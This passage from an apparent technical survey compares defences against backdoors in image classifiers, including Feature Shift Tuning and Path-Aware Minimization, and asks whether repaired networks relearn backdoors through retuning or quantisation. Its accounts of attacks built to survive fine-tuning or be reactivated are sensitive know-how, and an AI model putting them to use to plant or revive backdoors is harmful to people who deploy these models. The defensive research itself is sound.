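The second stage edits the network's final layer, which computes each logit as a weighted sum of features. LMR finds the features whose weights for class c changed most during the first stage and sets those features' weights to zero for every class. It then fine-tunes the network on clean images from all classes, so that the network can recognise genuine aeroplanes again without relearning the shortcut.

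The supplement to *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* offers a proof that the first stage works if the margin is at least as large as the biggest push a trigger can give. A margin of 3 does not meet that condition in the backdoored networks, where the target class already trailed by 6 to 8 points on clean images and the trigger still overcame that gap. The supplement's measurements suggest a better explanation, which is that the first stage also greatly weakens the trigger's push. The proof does not show why that happens, so the case for LMR depends on its experiments.

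On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, LMR reduced the average ASR of nine attacks from 96.80% to 0.53% and lowered accuracy by about half a point. The next best method, Li, Jiang and Yi's magnitude-based pruning, left an average ASR of 3.42%. With 500 images, the repair took 22 seconds on a graphics card, and ten images were enough to reduce the ASR of two attacks to about 0.5%. The table gives the results for ViT on 12 classes from ImageNet, including robust accuracy (the share of triggered images that get the right label).

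| Attack | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Robust accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.82% | 0.27% | 94.17% | 93.75% | 94.00% |
| Blended | 100.00% | 0.91% | 94.33% | 94.00% | 67.58% |
| WaNet | 99.36% | 0.45% | 94.75% | 93.83% | 92.92% |
| LIRA | 99.82% | 0.18% | 94.33% | 91.33% | 90.33% |

The LIRA attack trains its trigger and the network together. After the repair, the network no longer assigns images with the Blended trigger to the attacker's class, but it still mislabels about a third of them. The tests also cover VGG-16 and MobileNet-V2, but the published Blended figures for those two networks are identical, so one set is probably a copying mistake.

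Yang and colleagues also tested backdoors that stay dormant until the model is compressed. When they repaired the full model before compressing it, the attack success rate (ASR) averaged 0.72% across three such attacks, compared with 99.77% without the repair.

Two choices may have made these tests easier. The default poisoning rate was 10%, well above the rates at which Min and colleagues saw plain fine-tuning fail. Yang and colleagues also added the backdoors to networks that were already accurate, and a backdoor added later may be less entangled with ordinary features than one learned from the start.

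The claim that the method works across architectures is largely fair, because it does not need convolutions, attention or any kind of normalisation. The "channels" it prunes are the inputs to the final layer, so it does still assume that this layer is a weighted sum of features, as it is in ResNet, VGG, MobileNet and ViT.

However, the parts of the loss did not contribute equally on the two families. When Yang and colleagues left out the penalty on the suspected class in a test with BadNets, the ASR after the repair was 9.83% on ResNet-18 but 64.91% on ViT. With all three parts of the loss, it was below 1% on both. These figures come from different datasets, so the architecture may not be the only cause of the difference.

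LMR depends more on an assumption about the attacker, because it looks for one target class and protects the others from it. All 12 attacks in Yang and colleagues' tests had a single target. If each class has its own target, as in the attacks that defeated ABL, there is no single class to protect the others from. ANP and CLP don't assume a single target, and their inventors reported an ASR of about 1% against attacks that give each class its own target.

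## Fine-tuning after training, from plain tuning to Feature Shift Tuning

PBP and Logit-Margin Repulsion both finish by fine-tuning the network on clean data. Many defenders would prefer only to fine-tune, because it is much simpler. Researchers have disagreed since 2018 about whether fine-tuning alone is enough.

### Why fine-tuning can miss a backdoor

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) concluded that fine-tuning alone is not a sufficient defence against backdoors. It assumed that the attacker runs the training, and tested backdoored networks that recognise faces, spoken digits and traffic signs. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning, and after fine-pruning, the method the paper proposed.

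| Task | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Traffic signs | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |

The traffic-sign attack was harder to stop partly because it counted any wrong label as a success.

Liu and colleagues attribute the backdoor's survival after fine-tuning to neurons that output zero on every clean image. Gradient descent adjusts a neuron's weights only if at least one training image activates it. Fine-tuning on clean images therefore doesn't change neurons that respond only to the trigger.

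Fine-pruning removes neurons before fine-tuning the network. The defender runs clean images through the network, ranks the neurons in the last convolutional layer by average output, and removes the least active ones until clean accuracy falls below a chosen limit. Fine-tuning then recovers most of the lost accuracy.

An attacker can evade pruning by training the backdoor into neurons that clean images also use. When Liu and colleagues tried this attack on the face network, pruning alone did not lower the ASR until clean accuracy dropped below 23%. Fine-tuning can still change these neurons because clean images activate them. Fine-pruning cut the attack's ASR to 0% for faces and digits, and to 36.6% for traffic signs.

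### Three ways to strengthen fine-tuning

Neural attention distillation (NAD), the best rival to ABL and DBD in their original tests, uses two copies of the backdoored network. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, fine-tune one copy, the teacher, on clean data. They then train the other, the student, to respond to the same parts of each image as the teacher. At every position in the image, NAD adds up the squares of the channel outputs, which gives a map of where the network responds most strongly. The student minimises

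L = cross-entropy + β × (distance between the two networks' maps, summed over several layers).

With 5% of the clean data and ten epochs, NAD reduced the mean ASR of six attacks from 99.04% to 7.22%, compared with 37.36% for plain fine-tuning. However, Li and colleagues set β separately for each attack, which a real defender cannot do. NAD also needs a teacher that has lost the backdoor. In *TARE*, NAD at first succeeded in none of 14 cases, because the researchers had tuned the teacher at a learning rate that left the backdoor intact. With a better teacher, it succeeded in 13.

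Implicit backdoor adversarial unlearning (I-BAU) looks for a pattern that could act as a trigger and trains the network to ignore it. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, write the aim as

min over θ, max over δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ C, of the mean of L(f(x + δ), y),

where θ stands for the weights and δ for the pattern, which is the same for every clean image x. The most damaging pattern changes whenever the weights change, and I-BAU takes this into account in each update. It does not need to know the target class.

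Most of the I-BAU tests used a poisoning rate of 20%. In one test at 0.5%, I-BAU cut the ASR of a Trojan attack from 98.58% to 13.08%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. With 100 clean images and 20% poisoning, the ASR fell to 4.00%, but clean accuracy also fell, from 84.92% to 76.9%. On CIFAR-10, I-BAU took 6.82 seconds on average to bring the ASR below 20%, whereas NAD took 79.90 seconds.

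FT-SAM combines fine-tuning with sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that tries to keep the loss low even when the weights change slightly. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, found that ordinary fine-tuning hardly changes a backdoored network. The network already fits the clean images, so the gradients are tiny for all neurons, whether or not they belong to the backdoor. At each step, FT-SAM finds the small change ε to the weights w that most increases the loss, then updates the weights to lower the loss at that point:

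min over w, max over ε, of L(w + ε).

FT-SAM allows larger changes to larger weights, because the neurons most closely tied to a backdoor tend to have large weights. With 5% of clean data and 10% poisoning, it reduced the mean attack success rate of ten attacks on CIFAR-10 to 2.47%, compared with 38.81% for plain fine-tuning. Mean clean accuracy was 92.10%, nearly four points higher than with I-BAU. In the tests of PDB, however, FT-SAM was much less effective against a strong version of the Blended attack.

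### The case for fine-tuning alone

Sha, He and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, took the opposite view to Liu and colleagues. Their strongest evidence concerns users who download a pretrained encoder and adapt it to a new task. When the researchers fine-tuned an entire backdoored encoder this way, the ASR fell from 99.8% to 12.7% in one epoch. This adds no work for the user, since the new task requires fine-tuning anyway.

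Fine-tuning was much less successful when the user kept the model for its original task. On CIFAR-10, the ASR for Blended was still 97.8% after 100 epochs, even though Sha and colleagues tuned on a clean copy of the entire training set. They therefore proposed super-fine-tuning, which repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate. The rate swings between 0.0003 and 0.1 for ten epochs, then peaks at only 0.001 after that. High rates make the network forget the trigger, while low rates preserve its accuracy. Super-fine-tuning reduced the ASR for Blended to 8.1%.

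With 10% of the clean training set, or 5,000 images, super-fine-tuning left the Blended attack with a 95.4% success rate. Raising the peak learning rate to 0.3 fixed this in most cases but lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.9% to 88.1%. Few defenders have a clean copy of the whole training set, and those who do could train a new network instead, though that would take longer. Sha and colleagues also poisoned 10% of the data in every attack, so their results are weak evidence about attackers who can alter only a few images.

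### Fine-tuning at low poisoning rates

Min and colleagues tested two simple methods on CIFAR-10 at poisoning rates from 20% down to 0.5%. Plain fine-tuning adjusts the whole network. Linear probing freezes the feature extractor and trains only the final linear layer (the classifier).

Both methods worked at high poisoning rates but failed at lower ones. At 10% and above for BadNets, Blended and SSBA, and at 5% for the label-consistent attack (LC), linear probing brought the ASR below 5% and reduced clean accuracy by at most 2.5 points. The table shows the ASR at 1% poisoning for both methods and for two variants that Min and colleagues tried next. FT-init replaces the classifier with random weights and then tunes the whole network. FE-tuning also replaces the classifier, but freezes the random weights and tunes only the feature extractor.

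| Attack | No defence | Linear probing | Plain fine-tuning | FT-init | FE-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 100% | 99.83% | 16.72% | 3.18% |
| Blended | 98.12% | 98.98% | 82.36% | 61.23% | 8.50% |
| SSBA | 79.54% | 82.39% | 30.16% | 21.04% | 5.58% |
| LC | 99.16% | 99.98% | 94.83% | 89.86% | 64.97% |

At a 0.5% poisoning rate, plain fine-tuning left the attack success rate (ASR) at 99.07% for BadNets and 99.96% for LC. The ASR for SSBA fell to 12.69%, but it was only 50.20% before fine-tuning.

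A low poisoning rate therefore not only makes an attack easier to carry out but can also make the backdoor harder to tune away.

### Clean and backdoor features that overlap

To find out why the rate matters, Min and colleagues plotted the features of networks attacked with Blended. They used t-SNE, which places items with similar features close together on a flat map. At 10% poisoning, the triggered images formed their own cluster, but at 1% they mixed with the genuine images of the target class.

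This overlap would explain why linear probing fails. If a frog with the trigger has the same features as a real aeroplane, any classifier that recognises the aeroplane will also label the frog "aeroplane". Plain fine-tuning can change the features, but the clean images already get the right labels, so the loss on them does little to drive such a change. Sharing neurons with ordinary images helped fine-tuning in Liu and colleagues' tests, but it does not guarantee a repair, because fine-tuning changes those neurons only if the loss on clean images drives the change.

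FT-init and FE-tuning discard the old classifier so that fine-tuning changes the features more. Over the eight tests at 1% and 0.5% poisoning, the mean ASR was 74.36% with plain fine-tuning, 52.60% with FT-init and 15.11% with FE-tuning. FE-tuning changes the features most because the extractor has to adapt to a fixed random classifier. It also reduces accuracy the most, from 94.68% before the repair to 91.81% on average.

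### Conflicting results at 10% poisoning

Other tests cast doubt on Min and colleagues' finding that plain fine-tuning works at high poisoning rates. Zhu and colleagues found that, at 10% poisoning, it left the ASR at 82.22% for Blended and 90.04% for SSBA. Sha and colleagues' result of 97.8% for Blended was also at 10% poisoning.

The choice of clean images may account for much of this. Min and colleagues used images held out of the network's training. Zhu and colleagues used images the network had been trained on, as did Sha and colleagues. According to *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (2025), held-out images can make plain fine-tuning more effective, particularly against Blended, probably because they move the weights further from their backdoored values. The learning rates also differed, with Sha and colleagues using 0.001 for plain fine-tuning and Min and colleagues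 trying 0.01 to 0.03.

Overlap between clusters is a plausible reason for fine-tuning to fail at low poisoning rates, but fine-tuning can also fail when the clusters are separate. In Zhu and colleagues' t-SNE plot of the Blended network at 10% poisoning, the triggered images still formed their own cluster after fine-tuning had failed.

How well fine-tuning works also depends on the code used to plant the backdoor. In *TARE*, BackdoorBench's fine-tuning left a mean ASR of 1.5% on networks backdoored with BackdoorBench's own code, and 36.9% on networks the study's researchers had backdoored themselves. Someone who downloads a model doesn't know the poisoning rate or how the attacker trained it, so they can't predict whether plain fine-tuning will work.

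### How Feature Shift Tuning works

FT-init keeps accuracy but often leaves the backdoor, while FE-tuning removes more of the backdoor but costs accuracy. Feature Shift Tuning (FST) tries to avoid both problems. It resets the classifier and tunes the whole network, as FT-init does, but adds a penalty that keeps the new classifier from returning to the old weights:

minimise (mean cross-entropy on the clean images) + α × ⟨w, w_old⟩, with ‖w‖ = ‖w_old‖.

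Here w and w_old are the weights of the new classifier and the backdoored classifier, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The inner product ⟨w, w_old⟩ multiplies each new weight by the old weight in the same position and adds up the results. It is large when the two sets of weights point in the same direction, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they point in opposite directions.

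The procedure has four steps:

1. Save the old classifier weights and replace them with random ones. Keep the feature extractor as it is.
2. For each batch of clean images, calculate the cross-entropy loss and the penalty, and update both the extractor and the classifier.
3. Rescale the classifier weights so that their overall length equals that of the old ones.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 10 epochs on CIFAR-10, or 15 on the other datasets.

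Ideally, the penalty would push the features of triggered images away from those of the target class, but the defender has no triggered images. Min and colleagues use the old classifier weights instead, because these show which features the backdoored network relied on. The rescaling is necessary because training could otherwise lower the penalty without limit by lengthening w in the direction opposite to w_old.

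### An example with two features

Suppose a network distinguishes only aeroplanes from frogs, and its extractor produces two features. The old classifier's weight vector is (3, 4), which has length 5. The classifier multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the results to get a score, and outputs "aeroplane" if the score is positive.

Aeroplanes have features (1, 1) and score 3 + 4 = 7. Frogs have features (−1, −1) and score −7. The trigger adds (2, 2) to the features of any image, so a frog with the trigger has features (1, 1), the same as an aeroplane. No new classifier can separate triggered frogs from aeroplanes unless the features change.

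The table compares three possible classifiers of length 5 before the extractor has changed, with α = 0.2. The classification loss for a clean image is ln(1 + e^−s), where s is the score in favour of the right answer.

| Classifier weights | Score for the right answer | Classification loss | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4), the old weights | 7 | 0.001 | 0.2 × 25 = 5 | 5.001 |
| (4, −3), at right angles | 1 | 0.313 | 0.2 × 0 = 0 | 0.313 |
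| (−3, −4), reversed | −7 | 7.001 | 0.2 × −25 = −5 | 2.001 |

Plain fine-tuning would stay at the old weights, where the classification loss is almost zero. With the penalty, (4, −3) is the best of the three. The reversed weights have the lowest penalty, but they mislabel every clean image.

With weights (4, −3), the network labels clean images correctly but with little confidence. Training therefore changes the extractor as well, and might move aeroplanes to (1, −1) and frogs to (−1, 1), with scores of 7 and −7. The clean training images don't contain the trigger, so suppose it still adds (2, 2) to the features. A frog with the trigger then has features (1, 3) and scores 4 − 9 = −5, so the network correctly answers "frog".

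The trigger now adds only 2 points to the aeroplane score, down from 14. In a real network, tuning the extractor would also change what the trigger adds, so the repair depends on more than this geometry.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs

Min and colleagues tested FST on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and 1,000 clean images. They ran 19 tests, with six attacks at each of three poisoning rates (5%, 1% and 0.5%) and one attack at 0.3%. The table gives the means. ANP, the pruning method, removes neurons sensitive to small weight changes.

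| Method | Mean ASR | Highest ASR | Mean clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 87.81% | 100% | 94.06% |
| FT-init | 43.90% | 96.16% | 93.43% |
| I-BAU | 21.35% | 84.97% | 91.26% |
| FE-tuning | 11.75% | 64.97% | 91.50% |
| ANP | 7.90% | 98.17% | 90.63% |
| FST | 0.52% | 3.07% | 93.07% |

The I-BAU mean in this table is the average of its 19 individual results, which do not support the 54.46% printed in the paper. The paper also prints a standard deviation of 143.15 points, which is impossible for percentages between 0 and 100. With the corrected mean, FST beats I-BAU by an average of about 15.6 points across CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, not the 32.16 points the paper claims.

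About two-thirds of ANP's mean ASR comes from a single failure, the 98.17% for LC at 0.5% poisoning. Without that test, the mean would be 2.9%. FST's main advantage over ANP is therefore consistency. Its worst ASR was 3.07%, which is a good reason to prefer it when a defender doesn't know which attack to expect. FST also kept clean accuracy about 2.4 points higher, even though Min and colleagues helped ANP by choosing a suitable pruning threshold from a range of values.

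The comparison with FT-SAM is less informative because Min and colleagues tested a simplified version that they wrote themselves, as Zhu and colleagues had not yet published their code. The simplified version left a mean ASR of 22.09%, and the full method might have done better.

On traffic signs, FST had a mean ASR of 0.41%, compared with 15.71% for ANP. Mean clean accuracy fell from 97.40% to 96.17%, though the loss reached 4.8 points in one BadNets test. With 10% to 30% of the data poisoned, FST's ASR was at most 3.33% on either dataset.

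### Larger networks lose more accuracy

For Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, Min and colleagues used a Swin Transformer pretrained on ImageNet. They gave each defence 5% of the training set, or 5,000 clean images, because a smaller set would have reduced accuracy. The table shows means over nine tests.

| Method | Mean ASR | Mean clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95.41% | 85.22% |
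| I-BAU | 70.02% | 80.50% |
| FT-init | 1.90% | 80.38% |
| FE-tuning | 0.01% | 71.51% |
| FST | 0.19% | 79.67% |

FST removed the backdoors but lowered clean accuracy by 5.55 points, or about 555 extra mistakes in every 10,000 ordinary images. Min and colleagues call this a slight compromise. Many owners of a working product would disagree, especially if they had no firm evidence that the model contained a backdoor.

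FT-init did almost as well as FST here, and most of its mean ASR came from one BadNets test, where the ASR was 15.21%. On CIFAR-100, also with a Swin Transformer, the two were nearly equal, with a mean ASR of 0.38% for FT-init and 0.34% for FST. Resetting the classifier seems to account for most of the reduction in ASR on these networks. The penalty could hardly have had much effect, because Min and colleagues made it 200 times weaker than on CIFAR-10.

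### Is FST simple to use?

Min and colleagues present FST as a defence without complex settings. The code is short, adding only the reset, one loss term and the rescaling to ordinary fine-tuning. FST also takes little compute. On Tiny-ImageNet, it processes 75,000 images (15 epochs over 5,000), fewer than one pass through the 100,000 in the training set.

The penalty weight α is harder to choose. Min and colleagues used 0.2 for CIFAR-10, 0.1 for traffic signs and 0.001 for CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. They also lowered the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 for the last two, to protect accuracy. On CIFAR-10, FST was not very sensitive to α. Any value of at least 0.1 in their tests kept the ASR of BadNets and Blended below 5%, and larger values lowered accuracy by less than 1.5 points. But these results don't establish which value suits a new dataset. A defender could reasonably use the strongest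 penalty that keeps clean accuracy acceptable.

FST's results can also depend on the architecture. VGG19-BN ends in several linear layers instead of one, and FST failed when Min and colleagues applied the penalty only to the last. Applying it to all of them reduced the mean ASR to 6.18%, but one attack still succeeded 45.44% of the time, and mean clean accuracy fell from 91.53% to 87.15%. The mean ASR was about 2.7% on ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161, which needed no such change. FST depends far less on architecture than ANP does, but an engineer still has to identify the layers that act as the classifier.

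Rented services that offer only a few fixed settings can run plain fine-tuning but not FST, so their customers would have to download the weights to use FST.

Like every method in this section, FST needs clean data. The main tests used 2% of the training set for CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, and 5% for the larger datasets. Min and colleagues also tried smaller sets on CIFAR-10, down to 50 images, or about five per class. The overall ASR stayed below 2%, which they attribute partly to the fixed length of the classifier weights. They show the clean accuracy for this test only in a plot, without giving figures, and did not repeat the test on Tiny-ImageNet, where they considered even 2% too little. Finding 50 trustworthy images should be easy for a classifier with ten simple categories, but the result is much weaker evidence for a model with hundreds of classes.

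### Attacks that hide the backdoor's features

Min and colleagues also tested FST against attacks designed to make the network's features for triggered images resemble those for clean ones. Adaptive-Blend poisons very few images and adds others that contain the trigger but keep their correct labels. The trigger alone then no longer reliably predicts the target class, and the features of clean and triggered images overlap.

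With 150 poisoned images and 150 correctly labelled ones on CIFAR-10, FST reduced the ASR of this attack from 83.03% to 1.37%, and clean accuracy fell by half a point. A version that uses patches was slightly harder to remove. With 450 correctly labelled images, FST cut its ASR from 54.23% to 5.42%, and accuracy fell by three points. In another test, the attacker controlled the training and directly penalised differences between clean and triggered features, and FST left an ASR of at most 0.73%.

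These are good tests of Min and colleagues' theory, because overlapping features defeat plain fine-tuning. They are weaker tests of how FST would fare against an attacker who knows about it, because Adaptive-Blend was designed to evade defences that look for separate clusters, not one that resets the classifier and penalises similarity to its old weights.

### Later tests of fine-tuning defences

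The strongest independent support for fine-tuning comes from a paper that also presents a new attack designed to defeat it. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* tests 12 common attacks against 17 defences, including plain fine-tuning, I-BAU, FT-SAM and FST. Defences that work on a network's weights could easily remove even attacks with invisible triggers. The new attack spreads the backdoor across many neurons, and it resisted these defences. The attacker must control training, so the attack threatens people who download models more than those who train their own.

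People who train their own models may not be safe either. Wang, Li and Wong (2026), in *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack*, report that fine-tuning defences often reduce the attack success rate (ASR) of earlier attacks almost to zero, but that a new attack using only poisoned data keeps an ASR 50 to 85 points higher than the strongest earlier attack.

Some fine-tuning methods remove a backdoor only by damaging the model. In *LoRA as Oracle* (2026), which gave every method 5% of clean data, clean accuracy fell to 54.6% with I-BAU and 64.5% with NAD. ANP and fine-pruning preserved accuracy better but left an ASR of about 32%. These results are much worse than those in the methods' original papers. The paper's own repair method still left an ASR of 19.9%.

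Researchers still use FST as a baseline. *Class-Conditional Neural Polarizer* (2025), for example, compares its method with ten other defences, including FST, I-BAU and FT-SAM. FST's good results on images may not carry over to other kinds of data, since it failed on the Windows malware classifiers used to test PBP. Most of these studies measured the ASR straight after the repair, so they don't show whether further training could bring the backdoor back.

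## Whether a removed backdoor comes back

A repaired model with a low attack success rate (ASR) may still hold parts of its backdoor. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) checked for this by training repaired models a little further on data that included a few triggered images. Feature Shift Tuning (FST), which four of the five researchers had developed the year before, did badly in the test.

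### The retuning test

The extra training, called retuning, lasted five epochs. On CIFAR-10 it used 1,000 images, nearly all of them ordinary training images with correct labels. The rest had the trigger and the attacker's label: one image for Blended, two for the label-consistent attack (LC), five for BadNets and ten for SSBA.

Any network will learn a backdoor from enough triggered images, so fast relearning is evidence that a backdoor survived only if a clean network doesn't learn it as fast. Min and colleagues used two controls, a network that never had a backdoor and a backdoored network that they repaired by fine-tuning it on correctly labelled images with the true trigger. They used very few triggered images for relearning because even ten BadNets images would greatly raise the ASR of a clean network.

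The table shows means over the four attacks for ResNet-18 at 5% poisoning. BTI is a repair method that reconstructs a likely trigger from the finished model, then trains the model to ignore it.

| Network | ASR before retuning | ASR after retuning |
|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Repaired with the true trigger | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| ANP | 1.5% | 83.9% |
| FT-SAM | 3.0% | 87.3% |
| BTI | 1.5% | 92.1% |
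| FST | 0.7% | 93.9% |
| I-BAU | 2.9% | 98.3% |

Across the main tests on other networks, datasets and poisoning rates, retuning brought the ASR back to about 82% on average for ANP, the pruning method, and 85% for FST. The backdoor did not always return after ANP. For example, when ANP had removed a Blended backdoor planted at 1% poisoning, retuning raised the ASR only to 0.82%. With FST, the ASR after retuning was at least 56% in every test.

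Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, found traces of the backdoor in repaired networks without retraining them. They measured how the neurons most closely tied to the backdoor respond to triggered images, on a scale where a clean network scores 0 and the original backdoored network scores 1. Networks repaired with FST scored notably high, although their mean attack success rate was only 2.40%. They suggest that FST works mainly by resetting the final layers, which cuts the backdoor off from the output but leaves much of it in the rest of the network.

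### Too close to the backdoored weights

Min and colleagues explain the fast relearning with linear mode connectivity, a way of studying two networks by mixing their weights. If W₀ is the backdoored network and W₁ the repaired one, the mixtures are

W(t) = (1 − t) × W₀ + t × W₁, for t from 0 to 1.

A weight that is 2 in the backdoored network and 1 in the repaired one is 1.5 in the mixed network at t = 0.5. Min and colleagues measured the mixed network's ASR at each step along this line.

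When Min and colleagues repaired the network with the true trigger, the ASR stayed low until more than 80% of the mixture came from the backdoored network. With the existing methods, the ASR rose much sooner, passing 20% when the backdoored network's share was not far above half. They conclude that these methods stop as soon as the ASR is low, at a point where a little training restores the backdoor.

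This is only a correlation, and retuning need not follow a straight line between the two networks. A stronger test is to push the repaired weights further away on purpose and see whether the backdoor still returns.

### Path-Aware Minimization

Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), the remedy that Min and colleagues propose, does this during fine-tuning. It minimises

the mean of L( f(W + ρ × d/‖d‖; x), y ), where d = W₀ − W.

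Here W is the current network, d is the direction from W back towards the backdoored network, and ρ is the length of a step in that direction. The images x include clean images and images with a trigger reconstructed by BTI, all with correct labels.

Suppose a network has just two weights, with backdoored values W₀ = (3, 4) and current values W = (0, 0). The distance between them is 5, so a step of length ρ = 0.5 from W towards W₀ leads to (0.3, 0.4). PAM calculates the weight update at that point and applies it to (0, 0). The network at (0.3, 0.4) is closer to the backdoored one, so it is more likely to respond to the trigger. It can therefore still need correcting after the network at (0, 0) no longer does, and the extra repair gives the network some margin against the backdoor's return.

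In the same ResNet-18 tests, PAM's mean ASR was 2.2% before retuning and 4.6% after. At 5% poisoning, its mean ASR after retuning was 0.95% on CIFAR-100 and 7.5% on Tiny-ImageNet. The reconstructed triggers alone do not explain these low rates, since BTI also uses them and its backdoors came back. Adding FT-SAM's training method to BTI did not prevent this, and mean ASR after retuning was 96.5%. These comparisons are good evidence that distance from the backdoored weights matters.

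PAM lowered clean accuracy by 1.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 3.3 on CIFAR-100 and 4.9 on Tiny-ImageNet. Min and colleagues describe the loss as around 2%, which matches only the CIFAR-10 result. However, FST lowered clean accuracy more than PAM did on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet.

Against Blended, raising the step length ρ from 0.1 to 0.9 cut the ASR after retuning from 33.29% to 0.30%, but it also lowered clean accuracy from 94.03% to 91.99%. Min and colleagues used 0.5 for Blended and SSBA but 0.9 for BadNets and LC, which a defender can't do without knowing the attack. They suggest setting ρ so that clean accuracy stays above a chosen limit, such as 92%.

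PAM also lacks some of the simplicity that made fine-tuning attractive, because the defender has to reconstruct a trigger before the repair and keep a copy of the original weights during it. Min and colleagues do not report how long this takes, but the reconstruction probably accounts for most of the extra time, since each PAM update needs only one gradient calculation, as in ordinary fine-tuning.

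### A less favourable retest

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) repeated the retuning test with ten attacks in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*. They are a different group from the inventors of FT-SAM, but they were promoting a rival to PAM called BI-BAU. BI-BAU alters clean images so that they resemble triggered ones inside the network but keep their original content, then trains the network to label them correctly. The table gives their averages for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with the version of BI-BAU that does not need to know the target class.

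| Method | ASR after repair | ASR after retuning | Clean accuracy after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTI | 25.49% | 68.33% | 85.91% |
| ANP | 17.07% | 51.35% | 86.34% |
| PAM | 12.86% | 45.18% | 83.14% |
| BI-BAU | 3.91% | 12.48% | 84.18% |
| Repair with the true trigger | 0.44% | 10.04% | 87.35% |

PAM still did better than the older methods, but much worse than Min and colleagues reported. After retuning, its ASR was 82.50% for ReFool, 72.66% for Narcissus and 69.62% for SIG. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to BTI, which reconstructs triggers poorly when the network's features for triggered and clean images are mixed together. That cannot be the whole explanation, because PAM's ASR for the simple BadNets patch also rose back to 58.10%, compared with 3.90% in Min and colleagues' test.

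The retest may have been harsher. Zhu and colleagues report adding ordinary images equal to only 0.02% of the training set, which would be ten images on CIFAR-10, though they may have meant 2%. Even the network they had repaired with the true trigger returned to an ASR of 70.80% for ReFool, so for that attack a high ASR after retuning is weak evidence that a repair left part of the backdoor in place.

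BI-BAU's results also call for some caution. Zhu and colleagues gave it different settings for the attacks that are hardest to remove, which again assumes that the defender knows the attack. On Tiny-ImageNet, BI-BAU's average ASR after retuning was 31.91%, and clean accuracy fell from 47.82% to 36.29%. In their timings, methods that reconstruct triggers were the slowest because they train extra models, which supports the view that reconstruction is the slow part of PAM.

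### Who could retune a deployed model?

Retuning requires some images with the attacker's trigger and control over the model's weights. Min and colleagues accept that this makes it unrealistic as an attack. Someone who can retrain a deployed model could also put a backdoor in a clean one, using a few more images. The test is more useful as a measure of how much of the backdoor remains after a repair.

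A more plausible danger is that a company repairs a model and then keeps updating it with data from its users, and the original attacker slips a few triggered images into an update. In the CIFAR-10 tests, most backdoors came back when triggered images made up between 0.1% and 1% of the retuning data, while a clean network hardly changed. The company would need to filter its later data as carefully as if it had never repaired the model.

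Attackers can sometimes reactivate a backdoor in a repaired model without changing its weights. Min and colleagues did so through queries alone, as did Zhu, Liang and Wu.

Most users who fine-tune a model have no triggered images with false labels in their data. The retuning test always includes such images, so it is weak evidence about what happens to these users' models. *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) pointed out that earlier studies of fine-tuning covered only static models, whereas many real models receive regular updates with new data.

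The available evidence suggests that clean fine-tuning usually weakens a backdoor. Sha and colleagues fine-tuned unrepaired networks, trained on CIFAR-100 with a BadNets backdoor, for CIFAR-10. The attack success rate was 37.8% after one epoch and stayed at around 20% after 20 epochs. But users cannot rely on this, because *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors* (2024) showed that attackers can build backdoors to survive fine-tuning.

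### The missing comparison with training-time defences

No published study seems to have run the retuning test on a network that a training-time defence had successfully protected. Min and colleagues tested only post-training repairs, which they still considered more practical. Zhu, Liang and Wu and the 2026 retest also left out training-time defences.

Sha and colleagues (2022) came closest to testing this when they tried to put the same backdoor back into defended networks. With BadNets at 0.1% poisoning, the attack success rate (ASR) after three epochs was 76.3% on a network trained with Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) and 2.3% on one repaired by super-fine-tuning. The comparison is unfair because ABL had not removed the backdoor in the first place and had left an ASR of 89.6%.

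The gap matters because durability could be an advantage of training-time defences, and it may differ between them. HARVEY trains a fresh network on filtered data, so if the filter works, that network should behave like the control that never had a backdoor. DBD might do nearly as well, since its feature extractor first learns without labels. ABL lets the network learn the backdoor and then unlearns it, so it might leave traces similar to those left by post-training repair. The proactive defensive backdoor (PDB) never removes the attacker's backdoor. These are only predictions, but the retuning test could check them with little compute.

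### Quantised models

Many deployed models also change in another way after a defence has run. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, which saves memory and time. With b bits, it rounds every weight to a multiple of

s = (largest absolute weight) / (2^(b−1) − 1).

If the largest weight is 1.27, the 8-bit format INT8 rounds weights to multiples of 0.01, so a weight of 0.304 becomes 0.30. The 4-bit format INT4 rounds to multiples of about 0.18, so the same weight becomes 0.36.

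Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, tested five defences on ResNet-18 networks with a BadNets backdoor, at full precision, INT8 and INT4. They measured whether each defence detected the backdoor, not whether it could remove it. They used fine-pruning, normally a repair method, only as a detector that flagged a network if more than 0.1% of its neurons were inactive on clean images.

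| Dataset and precision | Clean accuracy | ASR | Defences that noticed the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, full | 90.8% | 99.8% | Neural Cleanse |
| CIFAR-10, INT8 | 90.8% | 99.8% | None |
| CIFAR-10, INT4 | 52.7% | 91.0% | None |
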